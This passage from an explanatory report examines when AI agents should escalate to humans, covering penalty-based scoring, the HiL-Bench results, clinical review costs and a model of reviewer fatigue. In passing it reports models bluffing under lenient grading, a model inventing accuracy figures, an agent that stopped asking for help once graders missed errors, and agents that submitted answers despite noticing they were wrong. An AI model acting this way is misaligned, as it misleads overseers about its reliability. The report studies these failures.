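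They also tested eight language models, which had to predict real human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then either act on the prediction or escalate. Each prompt stated how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that kind of case. GPT-5-mini tended to act unless the stated accuracy was below about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to escalate unless it was above about 91%. A business that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano could see its escalation rate jump even if its customers' problems stayed the same.

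Telling a model the costs of mistakes and reviews can help it decide when to escalate. When a mistake cost four times as much as a review, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 65% of the time by default and 87% when it knew the costs and had more time to reason. A small Qwen model reached 100% after training on worked examples. But when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the stated accuracy from the prompt, the Qwen model's score fell to about 84% and it began inventing accuracy figures, because it had learned to apply the decision rule but not to judge how likely it was to be right.

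### A score that makes honest escalation pay

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so a model loses nothing by guessing, as in the mathematics training described earlier. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading teaches models to bluff, much as an exam without penalties teaches students to fill in every blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

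A penalty for wrong answers fixes this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an escalation 0, and a wrong answer lose *k* points. An agent that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)·*k*

points for answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, we set *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t* and solve for *k*:

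*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) At the 90% threshold, an agent that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it scores higher by escalating. An agent that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average.

The next table applies both scoring methods to the two agents from the first example, and to two that make no choice at all.

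| | Right | Wrong | Escalated | Right-or-wrong score | Score with a 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective agent | 880 | 20 | 100 | 880 | **700** |
| Random agent | 810 | 90 | 100 | 810 | 0 |
| Never escalates | 900 | 100 | 0 | **900** | 0 |
| Always escalates | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, the agent that never escalates ranks first. With the penalty, only the selective agent scores above zero. The others tie at zero because an agent that is right 90% of the time breaks even at a 90% threshold.

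This is also the cost rule in another form. If a failure costs 20 times as much as a review, the threshold is 95% and the penalty is 19 points, so a company can derive the penalty from its own costs. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the instructions. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one may both be following reasonable rules, and the score would mostly reflect which rule happened to match the examiner's preference.

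A single threshold gives no credit for the difference between 91% and 99% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence with each answer and added a Brier score to the usual reward for being right. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that says 90% and is wrong has a gap of 0.9 and loses 0.81, while one that says 30% and is wrong loses only 0.09. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the model states *q*, its expected loss is

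*p*·(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)·*q*²,

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by stating its real confidence, and each company can choose its own cut-off afterwards.

All these scores depend on the grader recognising wrong answers. If the grader catches a share *d* of them and marks the rest as right, an agent scores higher on average by answering than by escalating whenever its chance of being wrong is below (1 − *t*)/*d*. At a 90% threshold, that limit is 10% when the grader catches every wrong answer and 20% when it catches half. If it catches fewer than one in ten, even an agent certain to be wrong gains by answering. The same incentive made the agent in the earlier training example stop asking for help.

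A company that knew *d* could raise the penalty to compensate. At *d* = 50%, raising it from 9 points to 19 would restore the 90% threshold. But *d* is an average, so the penalty would still be too low for the mistakes that are hardest to see. The rule is therefore safest on test sets with known answers, or on audited cases where a reviewer had enough time and evidence to find any mistake.

### Tests of when to ask

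*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks they can't complete without asking questions. Its 300 tasks, half software engineering and half database queries, contain 1,131 "blockers", which are pieces of information that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", but the task doesn't define how short a quick stop is. The agent can question a simulated human, played by a language model, which supplies the missing information if the question concerns a real blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

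The researchers kept a task only if models almost always failed it without asking and at least one model could usually solve it when given all the information. Agents discover most blockers only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

The benchmark scores both errors. *Recall* is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and *precision* is the share of its questions that concern a real blocker. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. An agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers would have 80% recall but only 8% precision, for an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

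The table shows the April 2026 results on the database tasks, with recall and precision turned into the corresponding errors. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Blockers missed | Questions that were needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 77% | 46% |
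| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 41% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 39% | 46% |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 wasted the same share of their questions, but GPT-5.4 missed twice as many blockers. Gemini missed about as few blockers as Opus but asked more irrelevant questions. On the software tasks, every model missed more than 60% of the blockers, and the best solved only 9% of the tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with a likely guess instead of detecting it.

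Models have since improved a lot. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 and Claude Fable 5.2 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with about 80% and 77%, which appear to be shares of tasks solved. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, since Opus 4.6 now has 38% across both kinds of task, up from 24% in the spring. But an agent can't solve a task without resolving every blocker in it, so missed escalations must have fallen sharply. The leaderboard doesn't show how many needless questions the leaders asked.

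Instructions and software also affect how often an agent asks. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran commercial coding tools on HiL-Bench. With stronger instructions to ask, including a warning that the agent would fail if it didn't, OpenAI's Codex went from solving 7% of the tasks to 53%. The best instructions for Claude Code raised it only from 3% to 15%. Every task in HiL-Bench has at least three blockers, though, so the agent always needs to ask. An agent told to ask no matter what would do well on this benchmark but could be exhausting to work with on a task that needs no clarification. Adding some fully specified tasks would test whether an agent asks unnecessary questions.

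Training can also reduce both errors. In the original study, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also earned a reward at the end for the share of blockers it had found. Its precision and recall both improved, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. The points per question set a threshold much like the one for answers. Under them, asking raises the expected score when the chance that the question is relevant is above 25%, so the model can ask up to three wasted questions for each useful one without losing points overall. A company whose engineers charge by the hour might want a larger penalty for wasted questions.

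Agents sometimes fail to escalate even when they have evidence that something is wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. On HiL-Bench tasks, Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Similarly, agents in the faulty-database experiment gave wrong counts despite noticing a warning.

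### When a handover looks like a refusal

In *𝜏³-Bench*, the current version of the AI company Sierra's customer-service benchmark τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and succeeds if it makes the correct changes to a company's database, such as freezing a card or opening a dispute. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that software grades all but one of the 97 banking tasks by comparing the final database with an answer key, without a language model as judge.

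This makes the grading hard to dispute, but it scores a transfer to a human only through its effect on the database. If the right outcome is no change, an agent that transfers the customer and one that refuses to help can leave identical databases, unless the transfer itself creates a record. If the task requires a refund, an agent that transfers the customer because it is unsure fails just like one that refunds the wrong person. At launch, the best model completed about 25% of the banking tasks, but that score doesn't show how many of the other 75% ended in a sensible request for help and how many in a damaged account.

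Answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page warns that 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline test have known problems, including incorrect keys and contradictory policies. An agent that rightly asked for help because two policies contradicted each other could still have lost the point. Sierra has since corrected tasks in the older domains.

### Equal accuracy, unequal review

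A hospital or bank wants to know how much staff time it will need to reach a given standard, as well as how often an agent escalates correctly. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated the staff time needed for 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits in *READY or Not*. A typical audit asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Cases below a confidence cut-off would go to a clinician.

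Let *c* be the share of cases the system keeps, *a* its accuracy on those cases, and *h* the clinicians' accuracy on the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*h*.

Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. In a hospital with 10,000 audits a year, Sonnet 5 would need 960 fewer reviews than GPT-5.4, although the two would look equal on a leaderboard.

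Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, counting ties as half. Applying the formula to the published results, we find that Sonnet 5 was right in about 84% of the cases it kept and GPT-5.4 in about 78%.

The 76% target makes the review figures look worse than they are, because the actual test was stricter. If clinicians are right 90% of the time, as Chatrath and colleagues assume, reviewing a random 20% of Sonnet 5's cases would already bring expected reliability to 76%. But Chatrath and colleagues chose each cut-off on half of the cases, aiming for 81%, and then required 95% confidence, based on the other half, that reliability was at least 76%. Reaching 81% with randomly chosen reviews would take just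 under half of the cases for either system, so using the confidence scores did reduce the number of reviews needed, and by more for Sonnet 5.

GLM-5.2 shows why the stricter test matters. It reached an estimated 76.2% with review of only 10.9% of its cases, but it did not qualify because the lower confidence limit was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no cut-off met the target short of reviewing every case.

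Coarse confidence values can also distort a comparison at a single target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet Qwen's review rate was 61.9% and MiniMax's was 33.9%. Qwen's rate was higher because its nearest usable cut-off overshot the target, giving an estimated reliability of 87.4%. This distortion doesn't explain Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4, because Sonnet 5 had both less review and higher estimated reliability. For most other pairs, comparing the systems over a range of targets would be fairer.

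The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that clinicians are right 90% of the time, which nobody measured. The cases a system escalates are probably harder than average, so clinicians may do worse on them. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if clinicians were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would qualify only if they were right at least 80.5% of the time. The more a system relies on review, the more reviewers' mistakes affect its results.

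### When more review makes things worse

The formula treats reviewers' accuracy as fixed, however many cases they receive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines what happens if their accuracy drops as their workload grows, as seemed to happen with Anthropic's testers.

Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and actions above a cut-off went to a simulated reviewer. The penalty was 1 point for a false alarm, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. With a perfect reviewer, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty, because the risk scores were too unreliable to rule out danger in any large group of actions.

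In the second simulation, the reviewer tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%. If the capacity *C* is 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
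|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every level of reviewer capacity, escalating every action was less safe than escalating fewer. Each routine action sent for review left the reviewer less attention for dangerous ones.

The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan presents it as a model, not a finding about people. The assumption overstates how accurate reviewers are when fresh, since real ones miss things then too, and it may overstate how fast they get worse, which nobody has measured. The best rates of 64% and 72% are also no guide to ordinary work, because two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous. The labels are debatable too. When Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label the actions, the cautious one called 45 of them safe and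 the pragmatic one 87, so whether an escalation counts as needed could depend on whose labels the company used.

A company should account for reviewers' limited attention when it chooses its cut-off. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. The 100 riskiest-looking actions include 15 of them, and the 300 riskiest-looking include 19. A reviewer who gets 100 requests a day catches 80% of the dangerous ones among them, so escalating 100 actions stops 12 dangerous ones. A reviewer who gets 300 a day catches only 30%, so escalating 300 stops about six.

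Three reviewers with 100 requests each would stop about 15, at three times the cost of one reviewer with 100. To find out whether stopping the additional three is worth the extra cost, the company would have to know how its reviewers' catch rate changes with workload. It could measure this by planting failures on quiet and busy days and comparing how many the reviewers catch.
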